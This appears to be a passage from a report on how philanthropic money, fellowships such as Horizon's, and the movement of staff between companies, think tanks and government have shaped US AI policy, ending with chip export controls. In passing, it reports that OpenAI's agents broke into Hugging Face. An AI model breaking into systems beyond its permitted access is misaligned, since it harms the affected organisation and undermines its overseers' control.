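|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | 2014, as the Lincoln Network | Longterm Wiki lists support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Right-leaning technology policy |
| Institute for Progress | 2022 | Early support from Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy | Faster scientific progress, skilled immigration and AI |
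| Center for AI Safety | 2022 in San Francisco; first federal lobbyist in 2023 | Open Philanthropy; the Survival and Flourishing Fund backs its advocacy arm | Severe risks, with a focus on chip security in Washington |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 2023 | Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism; later $828,049 from Open Philanthropy | Research on risks from frontier AI |
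| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | Gastfriend; later $3 million over two years from Open Philanthropy to its sister charity | Advocacy on both present harms and severe risks |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | 2023 | Anonymous donors in technology and finance | Opinion polls and advocacy on superintelligence |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which appears twice in the table, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries that AI could cause human extinction. He and Open Philanthropy also support groups better known for promoting innovation, which suggests that they don't fund only people who share all their views. But the group of people involved is still small. Caleb Watney, for example, co-founded the Institute for Progress and has since joined Coefficient Giving.

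Matsakis thought lawmakers should hear from people outside this circle. She argued that groups like IAPS and Colson's institute disagree about details but all worry mainly about AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet. Other foundations do fund groups with different views. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has given its first $18 million to twelve organisations, according to Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*. These include AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which focus on civil rights, workers and the power of technology companies.

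### RAND and President Biden's executive order

RAND is a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Matheny became its president after he left the White House in 2022. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND six gifts between April 2023 and May 2025, worth $32 million in all, and let Matheny decide how to spend each one. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that he used the largest, $10.5 million in October 2023, for a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund. Another $6 million went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

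These sums are small for RAND as a whole. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 financial year, of which about 71% came from federal agencies. But a few million dollars that RAND's president can spend freely is enough to build a new research group inside an institution that officials already trust.

The dispute began with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called RAND's role "outsized" in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it.

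More broadly, Cruz accused RAND of helping to write rules that would protect established AI companies from competition. Matheny was then one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023. Cruz called the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and asked RAND to identify everyone who had worked on the order.

RAND's spokespeople first described RAND's work on the order as initial recommendations for some provisions. They later said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it and that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

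The two sides disagree mainly about how much RAND contributed and whose interests it served. Alstott's six recommendations make it likely that RAND's ideas reached the people drafting the order. But the White House might have made the same choices without RAND, because its staff may already have wanted the same things. Cruz offered no evidence that a donor had asked for any provision.

He was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, since most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. But Moskovitz did have a financial interest in AI as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). By 2025 his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million, and that year he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The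 newspaper also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. This explains the RAND case better than secret instructions do, though such funding still gives the experts a rich donor prefers an advantage over others.

In any case, the influence did not last. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

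From 2023, the Center for AI Policy directly asked Congress to require licences for the most powerful AI models, with checks by independent auditors. It wrote a model bill, and its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. By its own count, three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

A former employee blamed both the centre and its funders. The centre had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two members of its founding team after disagreements about direction. Some people who knew the funders thought these mistakes mattered most. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund was unusual in supporting the centre, because most big funders of AI safety set a very high standard for funding advocacy. The former employee's best guess was that direct advocacy receives about $20 million of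 the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5%. The true share could be from 1% to 15%, because funders don't publish all their grants.

There are sensible reasons for such caution. A bad research project usually wastes only its own budget, whereas a bad campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or leave the country with a poor law that Congress never repeals. This is the sign uncertainty Muehlhauser described. Tax law also encourages caution, because Americans can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't give to them.

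But the preference has a drawback, because congressional aides have very little time for AI, and somebody has to turn a research paper into bill text and persuade them to read it. The former employee counted more than ten programmes that train people for AI safety research and none for advocacy. AI companies, meanwhile, can afford to hire experienced lobbyists.

About eighteen months after the centre closed, Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which includes both a licence and independent checks. The centre may simply have been early. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have done more to advance the centre's main idea than 400 meetings did, although some of those meetings may have made congressional staff more willing to consider it.

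### What the grants changed

The grants paid for a lot of work. CSET (2024) counted 93 publications and 200 briefings for decision-makers in government and industry in 2024. It is much harder to show that the work changed a decision. Outside CSET's research on chips, some of the best examples come from Toner's interview with ChinaTalk. A government agency choosing AI terms for an influential document told CSET that one of CSET's explainers had directly affected the choice. CSET also asked Biden's officials whether they had enough information to enforce limits on American investment abroad. Both cases are believable, but they come from CSET, and neither shows what officials would have done without CSET's work.

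The grants probably changed how Washington think tanks work. Toner pointed out that RAND now has a large programme on emerging technology and national security, and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, does more translation and data visualisation, as CSET had done from the start. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, had spent years trying to convince funders that competition with China mattered, without success. He thinks CSET exists only because they trusted Matheny. If he is right, the money brought this kind of research to Washington earlier than it would otherwise have come.

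There is less sign that Open Philanthropy achieved its original aim of making officials worry less about staying ahead and more about accidents. CSET titled its first spring symposium, held in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Toner said that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI is coming soon, and that CSET was only then hiring someone to work on frontier AI. The foundation had said that its grantees didn't need to share its concerns. Still, CSET's record counts against the idea that its main donor dictated its conclusions. It also suggests that a think tank in Washington gradually takes up the questions people there are already asking.

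### The funders in 2026

There is now far more money for AI safety than when CSET opened. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the foundation had directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated how much the largest funders would give to AI safety in 2026:

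| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

These are rough figures for AI safety worldwide, and much of the money goes to technical research. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical work rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The estimate of $1 billion for 2026 may be too high, since Berger warned in March that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

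Policy groups usually get smaller and shorter grants than CSET did. CSET started with $11 million a year for five years. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, offered most applicants between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, according to *Request for Proposals*. In the summer the foundation also advertised jobs in Washington for its own specialists in US AI policy, so some of its grantmakers will work in the same city as the groups they fund.

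The AI companies' success is also funding more of this work. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Moskovitz's charity now holds his shares in Anthropic, so groups that study the companies may have more to spend when the companies do well.

OpenAI also pays think tanks directly. In August 2026 it announced grants for 14 projects by independent organisations. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the grants as a way to test, challenge and build on proposals the company had published in April. OpenAI chose the subject, though the recipients can criticise its ideas. They range from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute, according to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026).

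Investors have also funded advocacy. Build American AI has launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy, according to a CNBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The group has ties to Leading the Future, a political fund whose contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The former Center for AI Policy employee thought the whole AI safety community spends about twice as much as that campaign's cost on direct advocacy in a year.

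## How technical people move between companies, think tanks and government

Grants can pay for analysts, but most people who know how advanced AI works have jobs at the companies that build it. Government hires few of them through its regular process and brings in others through fellowships, temporary assignments and political appointments, often for only a year or two. Some then move to a think tank or a company. Movement between government posts and the organisations they affect is known as the revolving door.

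### Why government has so few AI specialists

About 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By the report's count, that was nine people, compared with 288 who joined companies and 145 who took academic jobs. The government's share was 0.7% in 2021. These figures leave out people who move into government later in their careers, so they understate how much expertise the government gets.

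Pay is the obvious reason for technical people to choose companies over government. Federal salaries top out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the limit that applies to most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. In December 2025 CAISI, the government's AI testing body, advertised a job evaluating AI at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. The recruit could work in either Washington or San Francisco, according to the notice from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

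Hiring is also slow. The government designed its pay and job categories in the 1940s for clerical staff, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026). Agencies often have no recruiters who know how to find technical people and no money for tests to identify the best ones. Some jobs also require a security clearance, which means passing a background investigation before seeing classified material. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists clearances among the causes of delay and says applicants need inside knowledge of how federal hiring works.

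Brookings also counted job listings and found that the government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, with just over 1,600 of the listings mentioning AI. The share mentioning AI reached about 8% in 2024, during a hiring drive that President Biden had ordered the year before. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

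Federal agencies were losing people at the same time. About 322,000 federal employees left between January and November 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). AI staff recruited under Biden were especially vulnerable because agencies can more easily dismiss employees during their probationary period, which can last up to three years. Brookings could not establish how many of them left. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost 63 people from its research and analytics unit alone, according to CDO Magazine's *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026), which drew on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that examines federal spending for Congress.

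The shortage makes agencies more dependent on the companies they buy from. Some officials said they had trouble finding data scientists to judge contractors' proposals, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Yet contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI systems for which Brookings had details.

Some of the organisations that describe the shortage have an interest in it. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, places fellows in agencies. But GAO has no such interest, and the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, describes much the same problem.

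CAISI is a partial exception. It is small, but many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Even so, on 30 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its careers page still showed that neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the team that manages agreements with AI companies was hiring (NIST, 2026).

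### The ways in

| Route | Who selects | Who pays | Usual length | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiring | The agency | The government | Permanent, or a fixed term | Federal conflict-of-interest law |
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency, by agreement with the person's employer | The agency, the employer or both | Up to two years, with a possible extension to four | Federal conflict-of-interest law |
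| Congressional fellowship | The fellowship programme, then the congressional office | Usually the programme | One or two years | House or Senate conduct rules |
| Political appointment | The president or the agency's leadership | The government, though some advisers work unpaid | As long as the president wants | Federal conflict-of-interest law, financial disclosure and sometimes a waiver |

Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to work on a matter that would affect their own finances. An official with shares in a company can sell them, stay out of decisions about the company, or ask for a waiver. Former officials can't lobby the government on specific matters they handled.

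These rules are awkward for AI specialists, who often receive part of their pay in stock options or other equity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that few people want to sell such holdings for a short government job, especially if restrictions could affect their work long after they leave. Looser rules would bring in more specialists, but more of them would have a financial stake in the companies they deal with.

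The Trump administration has accepted more of that risk. In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire around 1,000 technologists for two-year stints, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). Most would earn between $150,000 and $200,000. About 30 companies agreed to help, and some would lend engineering managers, who would take leave to work for the government.

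Fortune (2025) reported that these managers would be subject to ethics rules but would not have to sell their shares. The companies also promised to consider the programme's alumni for jobs. Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, told Nextgov, "I think we can deal with the ethics issues." Under criminal law, though, a manager with a large holding in Microsoft should stay out of decisions about Microsoft contracts. The arrangement therefore works best for managers whose government work has little to do with their employers, though that may not be the work agencies most need them for.

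The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state government or certain nonprofits, but not from an ordinary company. The person stays on the home employer's staff, and that employer can keep paying the salary. As a result, a philanthropist's grant to a nonprofit can pay for someone to work in the White House.

Money from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, has helped pay for government staff. Politico reported in March 2022 that his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two employees of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that the office's general counsel had raised ethical concerns. That December it reported that his money was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration through the Federation of American Scientists. Schmidt had chaired the commission that advised Congress on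 AI, and he invested in AI companies. Schmidt Futures replied that the science office was short of money and that other organisations also paid for staff there. Even if both points are true, a conflict of interest remains, because officials who depend on a donor to pay their colleagues have a reason to keep the donor happy.

Short stints are easier to arrange in Congress. TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2016, selects and pays fellows, who then find an office that wants them. Its 16th cohort had 15 people, who would advise House and Senate offices on AI, export controls, cybersecurity and other subjects, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The executive branch's criminal conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover congressional staff, but a Senate rule requires outsiders who work full time in an office for more than 90 days a year to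 agree in writing to follow the same code of conduct as employees.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known placement fellowship in AI policy. Such fellowships train specialists and pay or arrange for them to work in a government office or think tank for a fixed term. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea while recruiting for CSET in 2019. He met people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, and "it was really risky to hire those people", he recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

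Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship under its own name. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for the first class of 15 (Open Philanthropy, 2022), or about $191,000 per fellow including the cost of running the programme. Ten fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. A third of the class worked on biosecurity instead of AI.

The fellows had varied backgrounds, and not all of them were technical. According to Open Philanthropy's biographies, one was a computational astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia and joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, where he supported the Senate's AI caucus. Another, who had just finished a PhD in machine learning, went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The class also included a nonproliferation lawyer, a physician and a former paralegal. Backgrounds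 remained varied as the programme grew. Washington and Lee University announced that one later fellow, an economics student, went straight from an undergraduate degree to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Horizon therefore supplies Congress with some people who have built AI systems and others who have mainly studied their effects.

Horizon fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on how policymaking works and how to write for officials. They then talk to possible hosts, and Horizon funds the job if both sides agree. The host and the fellow decide what the fellow works on. Some spend a year at a think tank and then move into government. For example, one biosecurity graduate planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks before joining the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*.

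In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot deliberately kept the pay well below what companies offer, because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary and thought that higher pay would attract the wrong people.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service became an independent nonprofit after the first class and spent $2.66 million in its first year. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing for its largest cohort, 35 fellows, that year, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. It took applications for the 2027 class until the end of August.

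Most Horizon fellows have stayed in policy or public service. When the programme had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, found that everyone who had finished was still in one of those fields. Horizon's call for 2027 applications put the figure at more than 90% of alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Lisa Einstein, a member of the first class, started as a fellow at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and became its first chief AI officer in 2024.

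These results are good, but they don't show how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway. Horizon chooses people who already want a career in public service, and some of them had worked in Washington before. It also counts think tank jobs as policy careers, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how many alumni work for the government. Zwetsloot himself said that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution and that government needed permanent experts of its own.

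### The dispute over who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI with Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarises Politico's findings, says that Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow who worked on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

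Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term dangers. They feared that Congress would neglect rules that would restrict companies sooner by addressing the harm AI was already doing. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation whose founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to the foundation. He said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing or training the fellows or finding them jobs, according to the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. He also said people who have worked at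 a big AI company are sometimes among its sharpest critics.

The replies are fairly convincing on the charge of direct control. Nobody produced an instruction from a donor to a fellow, and the first class included people working on fairness in algorithms, the kind of present-day problem the critics wanted Congress to address. But donors and fellows were less separate at the start than Levine's answer might suggest. The first class had Open Philanthropy's name on it, and the foundation made grants directly to fellows and some of their hosts.

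Horizon can also influence Congress without telling the people it places what to say. A senator's office may have only one person who understands how AI models work, and that person's view of which risks matter can affect which meetings the senator takes and what questions the senator asks. If people worried about extreme risks are the most likely to apply, Horizon can send many of them to Congress even if it ignores applicants' opinions. The senator can disagree, but may not hear from anyone else with similar knowledge.

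The conservative criticism of 2025 was about China and chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China. It added that two fellows had worked on such limits, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. The newspaper also found that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant.

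Its most prominent example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. He had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill, so the timing is the only evidence of a link. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence law, but Congress left it out of the final text. Banks had other reasons to introduce it, since export controls were already popular with Republicans who wanted a hard line on China.

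Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write laws about itself. This oversimplifies, because AI companies want different things. Limits on chip sales cost Nvidia money, while Anthropic has publicly supported them. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so his foundations' grants to Horizon raise a question about his interests, but his interests don't represent the whole industry's.

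Horizon replied that it doesn't advance policies or screen applicants for their beliefs, and that its donors and fellows hold a range of political views. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The organisations hosting its fellows included the conservative Heritage Foundation, and some fellows had published essays against heavy AI regulation. In November 2025 the Examiner mentioned the programme again in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article about a similar scheme that pays for journalists.

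Horizon could settle part of this argument by publishing what each fellow worked on and who paid for the placement. Congressional offices could publish the same information, and voters arguably have more right to expect it from them than from Horizon.

### Where people go afterwards

Jason Matheny's moves from CSET to the Biden White House and then to RAND show how a think tank can benefit when a researcher goes into government and comes back. Matheny had already built a research team on AI and national security when he joined the White House, and he learned how it made decisions before becoming RAND's president. According to the Washington Examiner, he told RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action".

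While running RAND, he also sat on Anthropic's trust and, at one point, on the advisory board of Horizon, which has fellows at RAND and other organisations. No evidence shows that any of these roles changed RAND's advice. But an official reading a RAND paper on frontier AI in 2023 might reasonably have wanted to know that RAND's president had duties to one of the companies concerned.

Paul Christiano moved from OpenAI to a nonprofit, then to government, and then back to OpenAI. He led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people intend, left in 2021, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team later became METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In April 2024 the Biden administration made Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he stayed on after it became CAISI. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

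Few people could have brought the government more relevant experience than Christiano, whose nonprofit had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. OpenAI now has a director who understands how the government tests its models. But government testers who hope for a seat on a company's board have a reason to go easy on that company. There is no sign that Christiano did, and he had spent years warning about the dangers of AI. Requiring testers to wait before joining a company would protect against less scrupulous people, but it would also make CAISI's jobs harder to fill.

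David Sacks, a venture capitalist rather than a researcher, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He worked as a special government employee, a status that lets outsiders serve for up to 130 days a year and keep another job, and he stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures. He sold some holdings, and the White House gave him waivers to work on policy that could affect those he kept. The New York Times later counted at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and denied any conflict of interest.

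Sacks's appointment benefited both the administration and the industry, because he knew the industry's founders and investors personally and broadly agreed with them. The potential conflict of interest was more direct than in the other careers described here, because favourable policy could raise the value of assets he owned. A waiver makes such work legal but does not remove the conflict.

Sacks remained influential after he left his job as "AI czar". In 2026 a frontier model went offline after a struggle among people close to the president. Transformer names Sacks as one of them, along with the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little effect, so hiring good specialists doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to them.

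Dean Ball was the main staff author of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Soon afterwards he left the White House for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which would work with researchers on policy six to twelve months ahead. Chris Lehane's group would still do the company's lobbying.

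Dean Ball explained his move to OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He thought the leading AI companies had become a new kind of political and economic power, and that he could no longer understand them properly from outside. He also expected more of the important decisions to be about how a company uses a model internally before release, especially to build better models. Rules that apply only once a model is released would not cover those decisions.

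If he is right, researchers in Washington are at a growing disadvantage, and the people best placed to advise the government will increasingly work for companies. OpenAI gains someone who knows how people in the White House think and whose writing many officials already read. Ball gains information he could not get at a think tank, and says he will remain free to publish his own views. OpenAI did not ask to review the interview, which is a good sign for his independence, but he had not yet started the job.

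Ball's independence will be tested when his views differ from OpenAI's interests. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models before companies use them internally, which is the subject his team will study. Ball may well oppose this on principle, since he worried about officials controlling frontier AI before he joined OpenAI. But now that the company pays him, readers will find it harder to tell whether that is why he opposes it.

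## How a research finding becomes government policy

Technical people who move to Washington still have to explain what they know to officials who cover many other subjects. In the best-known attempt, researchers proposed in 2019 that the government limit sales to China of the machines that make computer chips. The government adopted such limits in 2022, though it is hard to say how much the research influenced the decision.

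### Translating between engineers and officials

In 2019 Jack Clark of OpenAI told 80,000 Hours that the way technology companies usually deal with government leaves both sides poorly informed. The company sends someone who knows policy, such as a lobbyist or a former politician, and that person relies on an engineer at headquarters. The engineer never learns how Washington makes decisions, and the lobbyist doesn't understand the technology well enough to say where it is heading.

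Clark went to the meetings himself and told officials what the technology could do and where it might go in the next four or five years. He found that they plan about that far ahead but rarely hear a coherent technical account of those years. Congressional staff also kept telling him that they needed things to read, so he advised anyone interested in AI policy to start a newsletter on a narrow subject, though he admitted he was biased because he wrote one.

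Jack Clark's testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2018 illustrates his method. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) starts with a measurement. In 2012 the best system identified the objects in a standard set of images about 85% of the time, and by 2017 that had risen to around 98%, better than people who took the same test. Clark explained that the same basic techniques could also produce fake pictures, audio and video, then asked the members to imagine someone using them to put a politician's face on another person's body.

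In most of his requests, he named an agency or something Congress could fund. He wanted more funded PhD places, and pointed out that the University of California, Berkeley, had admitted 46 of 2,229 applicants for AI PhDs that year. He wanted the government itself to measure AI's progress, perhaps through NIST, the standards agency. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for the government before it closed in 1995, and offered to run a workshop in Washington on how criminals and others might misuse AI.

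The government did put its AI testing body inside NIST, but not until 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so the testimony probably had little to do with it. Will Hurd, the congressman who chaired the hearing, later joined OpenAI's board.

Clark also chose to leave the term "artificial general intelligence" out of his own text, although OpenAI existed to build it. The term appears only in the company charter that he attached at the end. He recommended that researchers and officials agree on ethical norms early, partly to avoid "reactive regulation" later. Many independent researchers thought the same in 2018, but the position was also convenient for an AI company.

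Helen Toner has done a similar job without working for a company. She told 80,000 Hours that she enjoys translating between "the weirdo existential risk community in the Bay Area" and Washington's "more staid national security community". Around 2017, people in AI would give her technical reasons why the United States and China were not in an AI race. She recalled to ChinaTalk that she had to tell them they were missing the point, because security officials were already preparing for a much broader competition with China and saw AI as one small part of it.

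Toner found that many people in Washington had never heard the argument for export controls, because researchers had mostly discussed it among friends and in small online groups. She thinks researchers often mistake busy officials for stupid ones. Officials often ask companies whether a rule would work in practice, but in her view a think tank with technical staff can tell them that without having a product to protect. Toner runs such a think tank, so she has an interest in this view, but it is a fair description of what officials need.

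### What each channel demands

In a private briefing, a researcher has to answer one particular official's questions. A published report also helps. Toner told ChinaTalk that officials often can't share internal reports because they are classified, so a public link they can send to colleagues is a "game-changer". The weakness of briefings is that outsiders can't check what the researcher said or whether it made any difference.

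Testimony is public, and the committee chooses the subject and the witnesses. The researcher has to make a case in a few pages that a non-specialist can follow, and then defend it under questioning.

Drafting legislation requires the most precision. Besides showing that a technology is dangerous, someone has to define which products the law covers, who must comply and what exceptions to allow. The work also brings researchers close to advocacy, or into it. Senator Ted Cruz criticized RAND's work on President Biden's executive order on those grounds.

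Anyone can take part in a public consultation. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to publish the proposal, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for information before deciding what to do. In a survey, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A researcher who wants to be useful therefore has to answer the agency's questions in detail and supply evidence.

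### Who supplies the evidence in public comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines how much evidence different groups supply in these consultations. It covers 40 federal consultations on AI, run by ten agencies, that led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The consultations attracted 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and unusable files were removed.

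They used a language model to extract the citations from each comment. To check it, they marked up 101 comments by hand, and the model found between 81% and 90% of what they had marked, depending on the type of text. They then compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length and for some organisations commenting many times.

| Who commented | Citations, compared with a business comment of the same length |
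|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times |
| Businesses | 1 (the baseline) |
| Individuals | 0.62 times |

In these comments, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This is surprising because businesses know so much about AI and critics have worried that they would bury officials in technical material. Trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as businesses did, so businesses may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

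Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official who wants to know whether evidence is independent therefore has to check who wrote each source, whatever kind of organisation sent the comment.

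About 42% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which researchers post before a journal or conference has reviewed them. After Tran and colleagues made their adjustments, no group relied on preprints significantly more than another. AI research moves quickly, so waiting for formal publication would often mean missing the consultation.

The study's title claims more than its data support. An "honest broker", political scientist Roger Pielke's term, is an expert who gives officials more options instead of arguing for one. Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations honest brokers because they cite many kinds of evidence. But an organisation can cite forty sources that all support the same position, and the researchers did not record what each comment argued for or how it used its sources. A business can also tell an agency something valuable without citing anyone,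 such as what a proposed rule would cost.

The researchers also could not measure whether the evidence changed any decisions. The earlier research they review suggests that universities may supply the most evidence and still have less influence than companies. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments, but that businesses and other well-resourced groups have disproportionate influence on the final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly so that their rules will survive in court.

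### The argument for controlling chip-making machines

Clark told Congress in 2018 that traditional controls did not seem to suit AI, because it is software that spreads easily and runs on ordinary computers. The following year CSET looked at what people need to build AI. Talent and data are hard to keep inside a country, but very few companies can make the advanced chips that AI also requires.

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. The machines build circuits by repeatedly adding and removing material on a thin disc of silicon. Photolithography machines use light to print the patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. These are so large that flying them to Taiwan takes several jumbo jets, according to Toner.

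CSET's argument was about chokepoints, which Toner explained to 80,000 Hours by asking what a buyer will do if a seller refuses. If the United States stops selling light bulbs to a country, that country will buy them from someone else, and only American sellers will suffer. But if only one or two companies make a machine, and a new company would struggle to replace them, refusing to sell it can hold back a whole industry.

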